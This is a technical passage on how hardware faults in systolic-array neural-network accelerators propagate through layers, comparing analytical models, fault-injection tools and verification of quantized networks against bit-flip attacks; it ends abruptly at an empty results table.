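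A small network shows how the error develops from layer to layer. It runs on a 2×2 array with 2-bit weights and activations, and every layer uses the weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Quantization divides each sum by four and rounds down. The last bit of the top left weight is stuck at 1, which changes the weight from 2 to 3.

With inputs 1 and 2, column 1 should output 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, but the faulty array outputs 5. Quantization turns both into 1. Column 2 outputs 7 in both arrays, which also becomes 1, so the first layer masks the fault. In the second layer, both activations are 1. Column 1 should output 3 but outputs 4, and quantization turns these into 0 and 1. The fault therefore changes the output of a two-layer network, although it has no effect on a one-layer network.

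A difference between the two arrays' outputs can also disappear in a later layer. With inputs 3 and 0, the outputs differ after the first and second layers, but both arrays output two zeros after the third. The model compares only the final outputs, so it counts this input as correct for a three-layer network.

The first row of the table gives the error probabilities found by going through all 16 input combinations. The second row is for a different fault, in which the first bit of the same weight is stuck at 0, so the weight becomes 0.

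| Fault in the top left weight | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last bit stuck at 1 (2 becomes 3) | 6/16 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| First bit stuck at 0 (2 becomes 0) | 10/16 | 8/16 | 5/16 |

As the network gets deeper, the first fault becomes more likely to cause an error and the second becomes less likely to. In the fault-free array, these small weights make the activations shrink from layer to layer. The second fault makes them shrink faster, so with each added layer the faulty and fault-free arrays end up with the same small numbers for more inputs.

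### The accumulator and the leaking effect

Each cell also has an accumulator register, which holds the running sum Y before it moves down to the next cell. A stuck bit in this register changes the sum directly, so the size of the error doesn't depend on the activation. Y is too large by SM if the bit should be 0 but is stuck at 1, and too small by SM if it should be 1 but is stuck at 0.

A stuck-at-1 fault in this register has a second effect, because all the cells share a clock and pass a value down every cycle, even when idle. A healthy idle cell passes down 0, but one with a bit stuck at 1 passes down SM. Kundu and colleagues call this the leaking effect. The leaked values and the real sum all move down one row per cycle, so they are not added together inside the array, but the final accumulator at the bottom of the column adds up everything that arrives.

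The timing determines the number of leaked values. Kundu and colleagues state that the array needs 2N + 1 cycles to process a layer. A value takes rᵢₙᵥ cycles to travel from the faulty cell to the final accumulator, so only values that leave the cell in the first 2N + 1 − rᵢₙᵥ cycles arrive in time. If the cell is in the effective area, one of these values is the real running sum and the others are leaks. The real sum contributes an extra SM only if the stuck bit should have been 0.

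When a 4×4 array processes a layer of four neurons, the operation lasts nine cycles. A value from the top row takes four cycles to reach the bottom, so five values arrive, four of which are leaks. The total error is 5·SM if the stuck bit should be 0 in the real sum and 4·SM if it should be 1.

A stuck-at-1 fault in the accumulator register adds to the column's sum even when the real sum already has a 1 in that position. A cell in the effective area always leaks at least N copies of SM. Later steps can still hide the error, for example through overflow or quantization.

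Cells that take no part in the computation can leak too. In the example of ten neurons on a 256-row array, row 246 lies just above the effective area. If a cell in that row is faulty, ten copies of SM reach the final accumulator. From row 237 only one copy arrives in time, and from rows farther above the effective area none do. Stuck-at-0 faults never leak, because an idle cell should output 0 anyway.

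### A stuck bit in the multiplier

The third type of fault affects the multiplier's output. *Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators* (Siddique, Basu and Hoque, 2021) gives the example of a 4-bit product, 0001, whose highest bit is stuck at 1. The product becomes 1001, which is 9 instead of 1.

The multiplier feeds the accumulator register in the same cell, so a stuck-at-1 fault in the multiplier propagates in the same way. In the model of Kundu and colleagues, the error terms for the multiplier and the accumulator differ only in which number determines whether the stuck bit already has the right value. That number is the product y for the multiplier and the running sum Y for the accumulator.

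The table gives the error each fault adds to the column's final sum when the faulty cell is in the effective area. A stuck-at-0 fault in a bit that is already 0 adds no error in any of the three locations.

| Location of the fault | Stuck at 1, should be 0 | Stuck at 1, already 1 | Stuck at 0, should be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight register | +SM·x | 0 | −SM·x |
| Accumulator | +(2N − rᵢₙᵥ + 1)·SM | +(2N − rᵢₙᵥ)·SM | −SM |
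| Multiplier | +(2N − rᵢₙᵥ + 1)·SM | +(2N − rᵢₙᵥ)·SM | −SM |

The array processes one layer after another, so the model applies the error term in every layer. From the second layer on, x, y and Y have to be the faulty array's values, which may be wrong because of the error in the previous layer.

### Errors in the printed equations

The table gives the rules that Kundu and colleagues evidently intended, but the conditions in their equations don't quite match them. For the weight register, their condition C₁ is true if the fault is stuck-at-1 and the bit is already 1. They then add SM·x when C₁ is false, but C₁ is also false for every stuck-at-0 fault.

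If its conditions are applied literally from top to bottom, the equation adds SM·x for every stuck-at-0 fault in the effective area, including masked ones. It also wrongly subtracts SM·x for a masked stuck-at-1 fault, which fails the first condition but meets the second, meant for stuck-at-0 faults. The equations for the accumulator and the multiplier treat stuck-at-1 faults correctly, but they assign every stuck-at-0 fault in the effective area to the branch for leaking faults.

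Adding the fault type to each condition solves the problem. The positive error for a weight should apply if the fault is stuck-at-1 and the bit should be 0, and the negative error if the fault is stuck-at-0 and the bit should be 1. Kundu and colleagues support this reading in the text around the equations, where they write that a masked fault has no effect and that only stuck-at-1 faults leak. The rule in *FLARE* is also consistent with it. The problem is in the equations as published, and the PRISM code behind the results may have used the correct conditions.

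The definition of the running sum contains a smaller mistake. The paper restricts the row index a and the column index m to 1 ≤ a ≤ m ≤ N, which would leave out every weight below the diagonal of the matrix. Both indices have to run from 1 to N independently.

### Results by bit position and number of layers

Kundu and colleagues tested the model on a 4×4 array with randomly chosen weights. Weights and activations had 4 bits, products had 8 and running sums had 10. Their overflow example has four neurons per layer, which fills the whole array, so no faulty cell can lie above the effective area.

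The first experiment tested stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1 faults in each of the four bits of a weight register, in networks of one to five layers. For both types of fault, the error probability rose with the number of layers and with the significance of the faulty bit.

Bit position matters because a fault in a higher bit produces a larger error, which is less likely to disappear in quantization. Kundu and colleagues explain the effect of depth by noting that the layers are fully connected, so an error in one activation reaches every neuron in the next layer. Reuse of the array also contributes, since the defective cell can add a new error in every layer. However, under the same rules, the second fault in the 2×2 example becomes less likely to cause an error as depth increases. The rise from one to five layers therefore holds for the networks they tested, but the model's equations do not guarantee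 it in general.

Because the model assumes that every layer has the same weight matrix, the faulty cell receives the same weight in every layer. If a stuck weight bit agrees with that weight, it agrees in every layer, and the error probability is zero at any depth. In a real network, each layer has its own weights, and the stuck bit would agree with only some of them.

For a given weight, each bit is either 0 or 1, so exactly one of the two types of fault is masked at each position. A weight of 1010, for example, masks stuck-at-1 faults in bits 1 and 3 and stuck-at-0 faults in bits 0 and 2. No single weight could produce an error probability that keeps rising from bit 0 to bit 3 for both types of fault. Kundu and colleagues may have used different weights for the two types, or averaged over several sets of weights. (The weight equation taken literally would also produce errors at every bit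 for both types, but nothing in the paper shows that the code contained it in that form.)

They also compared the trends with the accuracy of a digit-recognition network that they simulated separately.

### Results by row

The second experiment tested stuck-at-1 faults in each bit of the multiplier and accumulator of each of the four cells in the first column. For the lower bits, the error probability increased from row 1 at the top to row 4 at the bottom. Kundu and colleagues explain that a fault near the bottom has fewer MAC units after it that could mask its error.

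Their equations suggest a different explanation. Given the same activations, the cells below the fault add the same products in both arrays, and adding the same number to two different sums cannot make them equal. But the number of leaked copies depends on the row, because values from lower rows have a shorter path to the final accumulator. In this array, a faulty cell in row 1 leaks four copies of SM, and one in row 4 leaks seven.

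Stuck-at-0 faults would help distinguish between the two explanations, since they don't leak. In the multiplier, such a fault produces an error of −SM if the affected bit of the product should be 1, whichever row the cell is in. If the four cells in the column had the same weight and received identically distributed activations, the model would predict the same error probability for all four rows in a one-layer network. The published row experiment covers only stuck-at-1 faults.

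### Overflow

For higher bits, the regular increase from row to row breaks down, which Kundu and colleagues attribute mainly to overflow. A 10-bit register can hold numbers up to 1,023. Larger sums lose their upper bits, so the register stores the remainder after division by 1,024. If the leaked copies add up to a multiple of 1,024, they do not change the stored value.

The paper's example is a fault in bit 8 of the accumulator register in the top left cell, where SM = 2⁸ = 256. If the real sum already has a 1 in bit 8, the error is the sum of the four leaked copies, 4 × 256 = 1,024 = 2¹⁰, which the register stores as 0. Kundu and colleagues link this to a drop in the error probability to 0.125 for row 1 with one set of random weights. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, 0.125 corresponds to 8,192 of the 65,536 input combinations.

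The next table shows the same calculation for all four rows. Each entry gives the error remaining in a 10-bit register, first when the stuck bit should have been 0 and then when it was already 1.

| Row of the faulty cell | Copies of SM | SM = 2⁷ | SM = 2⁸ | SM = 2⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or 4 | 640 or 512 | 256 or 0 | 512 or 0 |
| 2 | 6 or 5 | 768 or 640 | 512 or 256 | 0 or 512 |
| 3 | 7 or 6 | 896 or 768 | 768 or 512 | 512 or 0 |
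| 4 | 8 or 7 | 0 or 896 | 0 or 768 | 0 or 512 |

Overflow can cancel the error in any row, depending on which bit is stuck. In row 4, the eight copies cancel out for all three bits if the stuck bit should have been 0. This cancellation disrupts a regular increase from row to row.

The example for row 1 has a problem, though, because bit 8 of the running sum can never be 1 with unsigned 4-bit numbers. The sum in the first row is a single product, which is at most 15 × 15 = 225, and bit 8 is worth 256. With unsigned numbers, the fault therefore always produces five copies of SM, and an error of 256 remains.

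Two other results for row 1 are hard to reproduce. For SM = 2⁷, Kundu and colleagues report an error probability close to zero and explain that quantization masks the fault by truncating bits. For SM = 2⁹, they report that the probability rises again because truncation cannot hide the whole error. They don't specify which bits the quantizer removes.

If truncation keeps the top four of the ten bits, it divides the sum by 64, so an error of 512 or 640 still shifts the 4-bit result by 8 or 10. If it keeps the bottom four bits, it hides these errors, but it also hides every error in the columns for 2⁸ and 2⁹, since they are all multiples of 16. Neither version fits all three results, so the published description is not enough to recompute the 0.125.

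### Signed or unsigned numbers

Kundu and colleagues do not state whether weights can be negative. The bit widths match what unsigned numbers would need, since products go up to 225, which takes 8 bits, and the sum of four products goes up to 900, which takes 10. Signed numbers would also fit in these widths, so the match is weak evidence that weights cannot be negative.

The weight equation raises a 4-bit weight by 8 for a stuck-at-1 fault in the highest bit. In two's complement, the usual format for signed numbers, that bit counts as −8, so the fault would instead lower the weight by 8. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, whose array uses signed numbers, allow for either sign in their error term.

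The overflow example, however, would work if the numbers were in two's complement, where small negative numbers begin with a row of ones. For instance, −3 is 1111111101 in 10 bits. Bit 8 of the first-row sum could then be 1 whenever the product is negative.

Unsigned numbers still seem the more likely reading, because the equation defines the model and the overflow example only illustrates it. If this inference is correct, ReLU never masks a fault in this model, because it only changes negative sums and unsigned weights and activations never produce any. A fault could then remain hidden only if the stuck bit already has the right value, the activation is zero, or quantization, overflow or a later layer removes the error.

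Trained networks normally have negative weights as well, so ReLU masks some faults, as in the earlier example where it turned both −3 and −6 into 0. Siddique and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2020 model, used signed 8-bit multipliers in their later study of faults. They injected the faults into simulated networks and did not use model checking.

### Assumptions of the model

The probability that PRISM returns depends on the following assumptions:

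- The array has exactly one faulty cell, with one permanently stuck bit. The user knows the cell, the register, the bit and the value at which it is stuck.
- All the layers have the same number of neurons and the same weight matrix, and each layer fits on the array in one piece.
- The layers are fully connected and have no constant terms (the bᵢ in the formula for a layer given earlier).
- The inputs are independent of each other. The user can choose any distribution for each input, but the probability of a combination is always the product of the separate probabilities.
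- Everything outside the faulty cell works correctly, including the memories, the final accumulators and the circuits for ReLU and quantization.
- The final accumulator adds every value that reaches it during the operation, including those from idle cells. The leaking effect depends on this.

The first assumption means that each run of the model covers a single fault. In the 4×4 array, each cell has 4 weight bits, 8 product bits and 10 accumulator bits, and each bit can be stuck at 0 or 1. That makes 44 possible faults per cell and 704 in the whole array. A designer who doesn't know which fault a chip has would need to analyse all 704 and estimate the probability of each, which the model does not provide.

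Factory tests can identify a defect present from the start, but *Special Session* (Kundu, Basu and colleagues, 2021) warns that ageing can also cause stuck-at faults in chips already in use. The method of Venkatasubramanian and colleagues could then locate such faults in weight registers. It feeds the array test inputs that have no common factors, so the error in a column's output shows which row contains the fault.

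For example, if the test inputs are 3, 5, 7 and 11, an output that is 28 too large must come from the third row, because 7 is the only input that divides 28. The weight in that row is therefore 28/7 = 4 too large, so bit 2 is stuck at 1. For single-bit faults, one such test is enough if the test inputs are odd, the column has only one faulty register and the test weights make the fault visible.

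## The case for fault injection and statistical estimates

The model of Kundu and colleagues gives every layer the same weights and treats the inputs as independent. Fault injection needs neither simplification. An engineer can run the trained network that will go into the product on real photographs and flip a bit in a simulation based on the actual circuit description. Correlated pixels, negative weights and convolutional layers need no special treatment, because the experiment runs the real network.

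Sampling also works well for networks with many inputs. The digit-recognition network that Zhang and colleagues tested has 784 inputs, which at 4 bits each have about 10⁹⁴⁴ combinations. An exhaustive method has to account for all of them in some way. A random sample of 10,000 runs estimates the error probability about as precisely for this network as for one with four inputs, although each run takes longer.

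### Levels of injection

*Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) surveys several levels of detail at which engineers can inject faults. The register-transfer level (RTL) describes a chip by its registers and what each one receives in every clock cycle. A gate netlist lists the chip's logic gates and the wires between them.

| Level | Where the fault enters | What it can show | What it misses |
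|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A weight or activation in the program | The effect of a wrong number on a full-size network | Registers, timing and control signals |
| RTL | One bit of a register in a chosen cycle | How often the hardware reuses a wrong value, and the effect of control signals | Faults in the gates between registers |
| Gate netlist | A gate or wire | Which bits of a product a broken gate changes | How many gates a real particle disturbs |
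| Physical device | Wherever radiation strikes the chip | Real faults, including several at once | The exact place and time of each fault |

Ruospo and colleagues worked at the software level with LeNet, a small digit-recognition network. They fixed one bit of one weight at 0 or 1, ran 37 test images and compared the results with those of the fault-free network. The largest layer has 3,211,264 weights of 32 bits, so it has 205,520,896 possible stuck-at faults. At the reported 47 milliseconds per image, testing all of them would take about 11 years. The researchers tested 9,604 chosen at random, which takes less than five hours.

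The weights were floating-point numbers, whose exponent bits set their order of magnitude. Every fault that changed the predicted class, or shifted its confidence score by more than 5%, was in an exponent bit. Ruospo and colleagues warn against generalising from one network to another, since even updating the weights could change the result.

Software injection is fast, but it can corrupt the wrong set of outputs. If a program flips a bit in a weight, every output that uses the weight is affected. In a chip, a flipped bit in a weight register affects only the outputs computed before the hardware reloads the register. RTL simulation models this difference, but *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) reports that it is four to five orders of magnitude slower than running the network in software.

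### FIdelity

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) showed how to get most of the accuracy of RTL simulation at the speed of software. The paper studied soft errors in flip-flops, the one-bit storage elements that make up registers. Nearly every flip-flop in an accelerator's arithmetic circuits holds part of a number that also exists in the program, such as a weight or a partial sum. The hardware's schedule determines which outputs use that copy of the number.

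One fault-injection study used NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia. In the version studied, each input value is sent to 16 multipliers at once, so a bit flipped in that value before it reaches them corrupts 16 outputs, while a flipped bit in a partial sum corrupts one. The injection program determines the affected outputs from a high-level description of the chip and corrupts only those.

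He and colleagues checked the method against 60,000 RTL injections, 10,000 for each of six layers from real networks. Of these, 10,028 produced wrong outputs or made the chip hang. The comparison went differently for three kinds of flip-flop:

- In all 8,262 cases in the arithmetic circuits, the software method produced the same wrong outputs with the same wrong values.
- In 138 cases, the fault hit a local control signal, such as one that marks a product as ready. The method identified the right output but not its value, for which it substitutes a random number.
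- The remaining cases involved global control flip-flops, which store settings such as the size of a layer. The method assumes that a fault in an active one always causes a failure. In the simulations, about 9.5% of such faults did no harm.

The researchers then ran 46 million software injections on networks for image classification, object detection and translation. For the object detector Yolo, they estimated 9.5 failures per billion hours of operation. They estimated that the strictest automotive limit would allow these flip-flops to contribute 0.2 failures per billion hours. A statistically significant estimate from RTL simulation would have taken more than 100 million processor hours.

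### ENFOR-SA

Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, do simulate the registers, but only for the small part of the computation where the fault occurs. The rest runs in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Each injection has four steps:

1. PyTorch runs the network up to the chosen layer. The program cuts out one tile, a piece of the layer's matrix multiplication that fits on the array.
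2. The tile goes to an RTL simulation of the systolic array in Gemmini, an open-source accelerator. The simulation leaves out the processor, the memories and the other parts of the chip.
3. In a chosen clock cycle, the program flips one bit in one MAC unit.
4. The tile's result goes back to PyTorch, which finishes the layer and runs the rest of the network. The fault counts as critical if it changes the predicted class.

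Other tools add fault-injection code to the circuit description. HDFIT, which Tonetto and colleagues use for comparison, adds it to every assignment of a value, and an 8×8 array has 632 of these assignments. The extra code slows every simulated cycle, even though each run needs only one fault.

ENFOR-SA avoids this by using the order in which the simulator updates registers. When a value moves between cells, the simulator copies it into the receiving register before loading a new value into the sending register. If the program flips a bit in the sending register just before this update, the simulator copies the wrong bit into the receiving register, then loads the correct new value into the sending register. The result is the same as if the fault had hit only the receiving register.

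For the first layer of the image classifier ResNet50 on an 8×8 array, this simulation took 5.86 seconds, while simulating the whole chip took 76 minutes. Across five array sizes, the speedup averaged 569 times and was at least 198 times. In a full injection campaign, PyTorch runs nearly all the computation, and only one tile per fault needs the RTL simulation. Campaigns on ten networks therefore took only 6% longer on average than software injection, and at most 15% longer.

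To check ENFOR-SA's accuracy, Tonetto and colleagues gave it and HDFIT the same matrices and faults. Both tools produced identical wrong outputs. This is good evidence that ENFOR-SA's shortcut loses no accuracy compared with a fully instrumented simulation of the array. The comparison doesn't test whether a particle strike in a real chip acts like a single flipped bit, because both tools model it that way.

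The campaigns covered 640 photographs and nearly 42 million faults. The table shows the percentage of injections that changed the predicted class for four of the networks, and the average across all ten.

| Network | Software injection | RTL injection |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| Average of ten | 2.98% | 0.55% |

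Software injection overstated the risk about fivefold on average. No single correction factor would fix this, because the overstatement ranged from a factor of 1.6 for GoogLeNet to 11 for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer. Software injection also wrongly ranked DeiT-T, rather than MobileNetV2, as the most vulnerable network.

He and colleagues found the opposite error on NVDLA, where simple software injection underestimated the failure rate by a factor of up to 25. The difference probably comes largely from which faults each group counted. He and colleagues included the whole accelerator, where global control flip-flops make up 11.3% of all flip-flops and account for the largest share of failures. Simple software injection has no equivalent of these control faults. Tonetto and colleagues injected faults only into the array, where the hardware masks many of them, for example when a cell multiplies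 a corrupted weight by zero. Software injection can therefore overestimate or underestimate the failure rate, so its results are not a safe upper bound.

The RTL simulation also shows that faults in the upper rows do more damage. Each Gemmini cell has a control signal that makes it take over the running sum from the cell above. If a fault switches this signal on during a computation, the cell loses its own sum and passes the signal down, which corrupts the rest of the column. In the model of Kundu and colleagues, however, the lower rows were often riskier because of the leaking effect. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different faults in different kinds of array, but a rule about which rows to protect may not carry over to another design.

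ENFOR-SA's speed depends on the fault being transient. A stuck-at fault can affect every tile that passes through the defective cell, so all of these tiles would need RTL simulation. The 5.86 seconds for the first layer of ResNet50 give a sense of how long this would take, since the layer would have to run again for every fault and every image.

### How many runs are enough

Ruospo and colleagues calculate the size of a sample with a standard formula:

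n = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · p · (1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible cases, e is the margin of error and p is the probability being estimated. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Because p is unknown beforehand, researchers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

As N grows, n approaches t² · p · (1 − p) / e². For a margin of one percentage point, this limit is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604. Four 4-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, for which the full formula gives 8,377 runs. Sampling saves little here, since a computer can easily run all 65,536. Sixteen such inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and 9,604 runs are still enough.

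However, reducing the margin of error to a tenth of a percentage point multiplies the limit on the sample size by 100, to 960,400. With only 65,536 combinations, the formula then gives a sample size of 61,350. Running the remaining 4,186 would eliminate the sampling error.

The margin of error also covers only what the researchers sampled. In the LeNet study, they sampled faults and tested them all on the same 37 images, so the margin applies only to the choice of faults. A larger sample of faults would not show how the network behaves on other images.

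Very small probabilities are harder to establish. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁹, this chance must be at most 0.05 when p is 10⁻⁹. That takes about 3 billion runs without a failure, or about four and a half years on one computer at 47 milliseconds per run. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7 billion runs.

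Exhaustive methods keep an advantage here, provided that their model is right. Eight 4-bit inputs have about 4.3 billion combinations. If all are equally likely, an error probability below 10⁻⁹ means that at most four of them fail. A sample of 9,604 would almost certainly miss those four, whereas an exhaustive calculation would count them. It could also show that none fail, which no partial sample can do. (Statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from randomly chosen paths of a Markov chain, shares this limitation of sampling.)

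Soft errors rarely require such extreme sampling, because most of the safety comes from how seldom they occur. In *API-based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN-Accelerators*, Omland, Peng and colleagues separate the probability that a fault occurs from the probability that it then causes a failure. They cite a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for safety-critical functions in cars. Suppose that a soft error hits an accelerator once in a million hours and 0.5% of soft errors change the network's answer. The failure rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. Fault injection only has to estimate the 0.5%, and about 19,000 runs would do so to within 0.1 percentage points. The soft error rate has to come from another source, such as beam tests.

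This separation helps much less with a permanent defect, because every run then depends on masking. If the requirement is 10⁻⁹ failures per run, the tests have to demonstrate that figure directly.

### Calculating the error instead of simulating the hardware

Some methods replace part of the simulation with formulas. Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin (2025), in *FORTALESA*, calculate how a fault in an output-stationary array changes a layer's output, and add that error to the correct output in PyTorch. The location of the fault determines the pattern:

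- A flipped bit in a weight register travels down the column with the weight. It corrupts a line of values in one output channel, which is the set of results from one convolution filter.
- A flipped bit in an input register travels along the row and corrupts the value at one position in several channels.
- A flipped bit in a multiplier or a partial sum corrupts a single value.

For a weight register, the size of the error follows the same rule as in the 2020 model of Kundu and colleagues. Cherezova and colleagues also give the correct sign when the affected bit is the sign bit of a negative number, which the 2020 equations don't cover. A stuck-at fault produces a pattern in every tile, and its errors add up over the whole sum.

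This approach combines formulas like those of the 2020 model with real networks and images. Cherezova and colleagues used it on the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-11, running 10,000 test inputs for each fault. They still sampled the soft errors. For their margin of error of five percentage points, the sample-size formula requires at most 385 soft errors per layer. They report no comparison with RTL simulation, so the evidence for the formulas is weaker than the evidence for FIdelity or ENFOR-SA.

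*Thales* estimates the probability that a soft error hits a particular number. In hardware, a number that stays in a register longer is more likely to be hit, but software injection tools commonly pick weights and activations with equal probability. For the case where all flip-flops are equally sensitive, Tyagi and colleagues multiply three fractions: the layer's share of the running time, the share of flip-flops that hold that type of number, and one divided by how many numbers of that type the layer has. For example, if a layer takes two thirds of the time, a quarter of the flip-flops hold input activations and the layer has 1,000 of them, each activation has a probability of 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/1,000 = 1/6,000.

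Tyagi and colleagues tested these probabilities against RTL simulation. They simulated all 2.6 billion combinations of flip-flop, bit and clock cycle for one small layer, and samples of the combinations for layers from larger networks. The calculated and simulated probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998.

Tyagi and colleagues then used the probabilities to estimate a network's average accuracy after a soft error. The estimate depended on how much of the hardware was in use, because a soft error does no harm in a register that holds no useful value. A stuck-at fault in an idle cell can still do harm, through the leaking effect. The small image classifier CifarNet used 26% of the array's capacity, and ResNet-18 used 37%. When the researchers assumed full use, their estimates were off by 4.34% for CifarNet and 6.35% for ResNet-18. With the actual usage figures, the errors fell to 0.70% and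 1.58%.

The improvement depends on utilisation figures from RTL simulation, which the method was meant to avoid. The percentage errors also make the estimates look better than they are for some purposes, because they are relative to an accuracy of about 0.9, most of which remains after the fault. The errors are larger as a share of the accuracy lost to the fault.

The unequal probabilities also affect sampling. Calculating the average exactly for the image classifier MobileNet would mean testing about 3.5 billion faults, which would take 111 years at one second each. If a program picks faults uniformly and then weights the results by their true probabilities, a few heavily weighted faults can dominate the estimate. For three larger networks, the estimated accuracy was above 100% even after several thousand samples. Tyagi and colleagues instead picked likely faults more often (importance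 sampling), and the estimates settled much sooner. The figure of 9,604 runs therefore applies only if the program draws cases with their true probabilities.

*Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses a normal distribution to describe the combined effect of many soft errors. Each value in a later layer accumulates small errors from many earlier values. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random errors is approximately normal, so its typical size is enough to describe it.

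Huang and colleagues measure this size by a ratio r, the typical error divided by the typical activation. For 8-bit numbers between −B and B, a flip in the highest bit changes the value by B, a flip in the next by B/2, and so on. The root-mean-square change for a random bit is about B/√6. A layer enlarges or shrinks the errors and the activations by about the same factor, so r stays nearly constant from layer to layer. Independent errors from different layers combine as r² = r₁² + r₂² + …

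With two classes, the network chooses correctly as long as the errors don't reverse the order of the two scores. Huang and colleagues derive the probability of this as

½ + ½ · erf(1/r)

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. If r is 0.5, the formula gives 99.8%. If the errors are as large as the activations, so that r is 1, it gives 92%.

A version of the formula for many classes matched simulations that repeated one image 10,000 times, but it fitted less well for 10,000 different images because it does not account for some images being easier to classify than others. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced it with a curve fitted to a few simulated points. They estimate that this cut the simulation time needed to find the accuracy at 32 error rates by a factor of 128. Finding the three most fragile layers of a network took 560 times less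 simulation.

The constant ratio need not contradict Kundu and colleagues' finding of more errors in deeper networks, because r measures the relative size of an error, while they counted any difference in the output. Their defect could also add a new error in every layer. The normal approximation is also a poor fit for such a defect. A stuck bit in a weight register always shifts the column's sum in the same direction when the activations are positive, so its errors do not average to zero, as the approximation requires.

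## The case for proofs that no fault changes the answer

The probabilities from model checking and fault injection depend on assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. A designer who doesn't know the distribution can instead try to prove that no fault of a stated kind changes the answer for any input in a stated range. Such a proof holds for every distribution over that range. In the reachability equations, no path leads to an error state, so the probability of reaching one is 0 whatever the transition probabilities are.

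Worst-case proofs also suit deliberate attacks. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. An attacker looks for the most damaging bit, so an average over random faults underestimates the danger.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called BFAVerifier. The user gives it a quantized network, a region of inputs and the largest number of bits that may flip in any one parameter (a weight or a constant term). The tool then tries either to prove that the predicted class stays the same or to find a flip and an input that change it.

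### One flipped sign bit

The paper's example is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Its weights are 4-bit numbers in two's complement, so the leftmost bit counts as −8. Before using the stored weights, the network multiplies them by a scale factor of 1/10 in the hidden layer and 1/7 in the output layer. The table shows the calculation when both inputs are 1.

| Neuron | Stored weights | Result |
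|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | −7, −3 | −1, which ReLU turns into 0 |
| Hidden 2 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| Output 1 | −7, 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 6, −1 | −1/7 |

Output 1 is higher, so the network predicts class 1. The last weight, −1, is 1111 in binary. If its sign bit flips, it becomes 0111, or 7. Output 2 then rises from −1/7 to 1, and the prediction changes to class 2.

The eight weights have 32 bits in total. For this input, the only other flip that changes the class is in the sign bit of the 0 in output 1, which turns that weight into −8.

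### From flipped bits to intervals

Checking every flip separately takes a long time. An 8-bit parameter has 8 possible single-bit flips, but there are 162 ways to flip up to four of its bits. BFAVerifier therefore checks many flips at once:

1. It takes one parameter and groups the values that flips could give it into two intervals, one for positive values and one for negative values.
2. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every input in the region and every value in the interval.
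3. If the correct class has the highest score throughout, all the flips in the interval are harmless. If not, the tool splits the interval in half and tries again, if necessary down to single values.
4. After going through all the parameters, it passes the unresolved ones to an exact solver.

In the example, a single flip can change the weight −1 to −5, −3, −2 or 7. The interval from −5 to −2 covers the first three values, and 7 is checked separately. Suppose both inputs can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. The first hidden neuron is then always 0 after ReLU, and the second lies between 0.9 and 1.1. For weights from −5 to −2, output 2 lies between about −0.79 and −0.26, while output 1 stays at 0. This one calculation proves that three of the flips are harmless for every input in the region. For 7, output 2 is at least 0.9, so the proof fails.

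In larger networks, the calculated bounds are often wider than the true range. One reason is that an interval contains values that no flip produces, such as −4 in the example. Another is that BFAVerifier encloses the bent graph of ReLU between straight lines. If a neuron's sum lies between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from an output of 0 at a sum of −1 to an output of 3 at a sum of 3. At a sum of 0, the line allows an output of 0.75, although ReLU gives 0. If the next weight can be anything from 2 to 4, the tool multiplies the upper line by 4, which raises the bound at a sum of 0 to 3.

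BFAVerifier limits this loss of precision by expressing its bounds in terms of earlier neurons, a technique from the verifier DeepPoly. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, separate ranges for 2x and x would put 2x − x between −1 and 2, while keeping the expressions shows that the difference is x. Bounds that are too wide can make a harmless flip look dangerous, but never the reverse, so a successful proof is still valid.

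### The exact step

For the unresolved parameters, BFAVerifier writes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each possible flip has a variable that is 0 or 1, and these variables must add up to 1, so exactly one flip takes place. Other conditions describe the input region, the network and a wrong prediction. The commercial solver Gurobi then searches for values that satisfy all the conditions. Any solution gives a flip and an input that together change the class. If Gurobi proves that there is no solution, the network is safe from these flips throughout the input region.

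The exact step can take a very long time. Finding a harmful combination of flip and input is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

### How often the proofs succeed

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested digit-recognition networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, parameters of 4 or 8 bits, and up to one, two or four flipped bits. They first compared the interval method with checking each flip separately, on a random selection of parameters from each layer. The interval method cut computing time from about 488 to 15 GPU hours for 8-bit networks, and from 73 to 14 hours for 4-bit networks, which have fewer possible flips. It missed none of the parameters that separate checks had proved safe.

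Proving that a whole network is safe is harder, because a single vulnerable parameter refutes the claim. The next table shows the results when any parameter could be faulty, with a time limit of one hour per task. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks have 300 hidden neurons, and the researchers used only safety properties that they could prove for the fault-free networks. The row for small networks covers 8-bit parameters, single bit flips and unaltered images.

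| Benchmark | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
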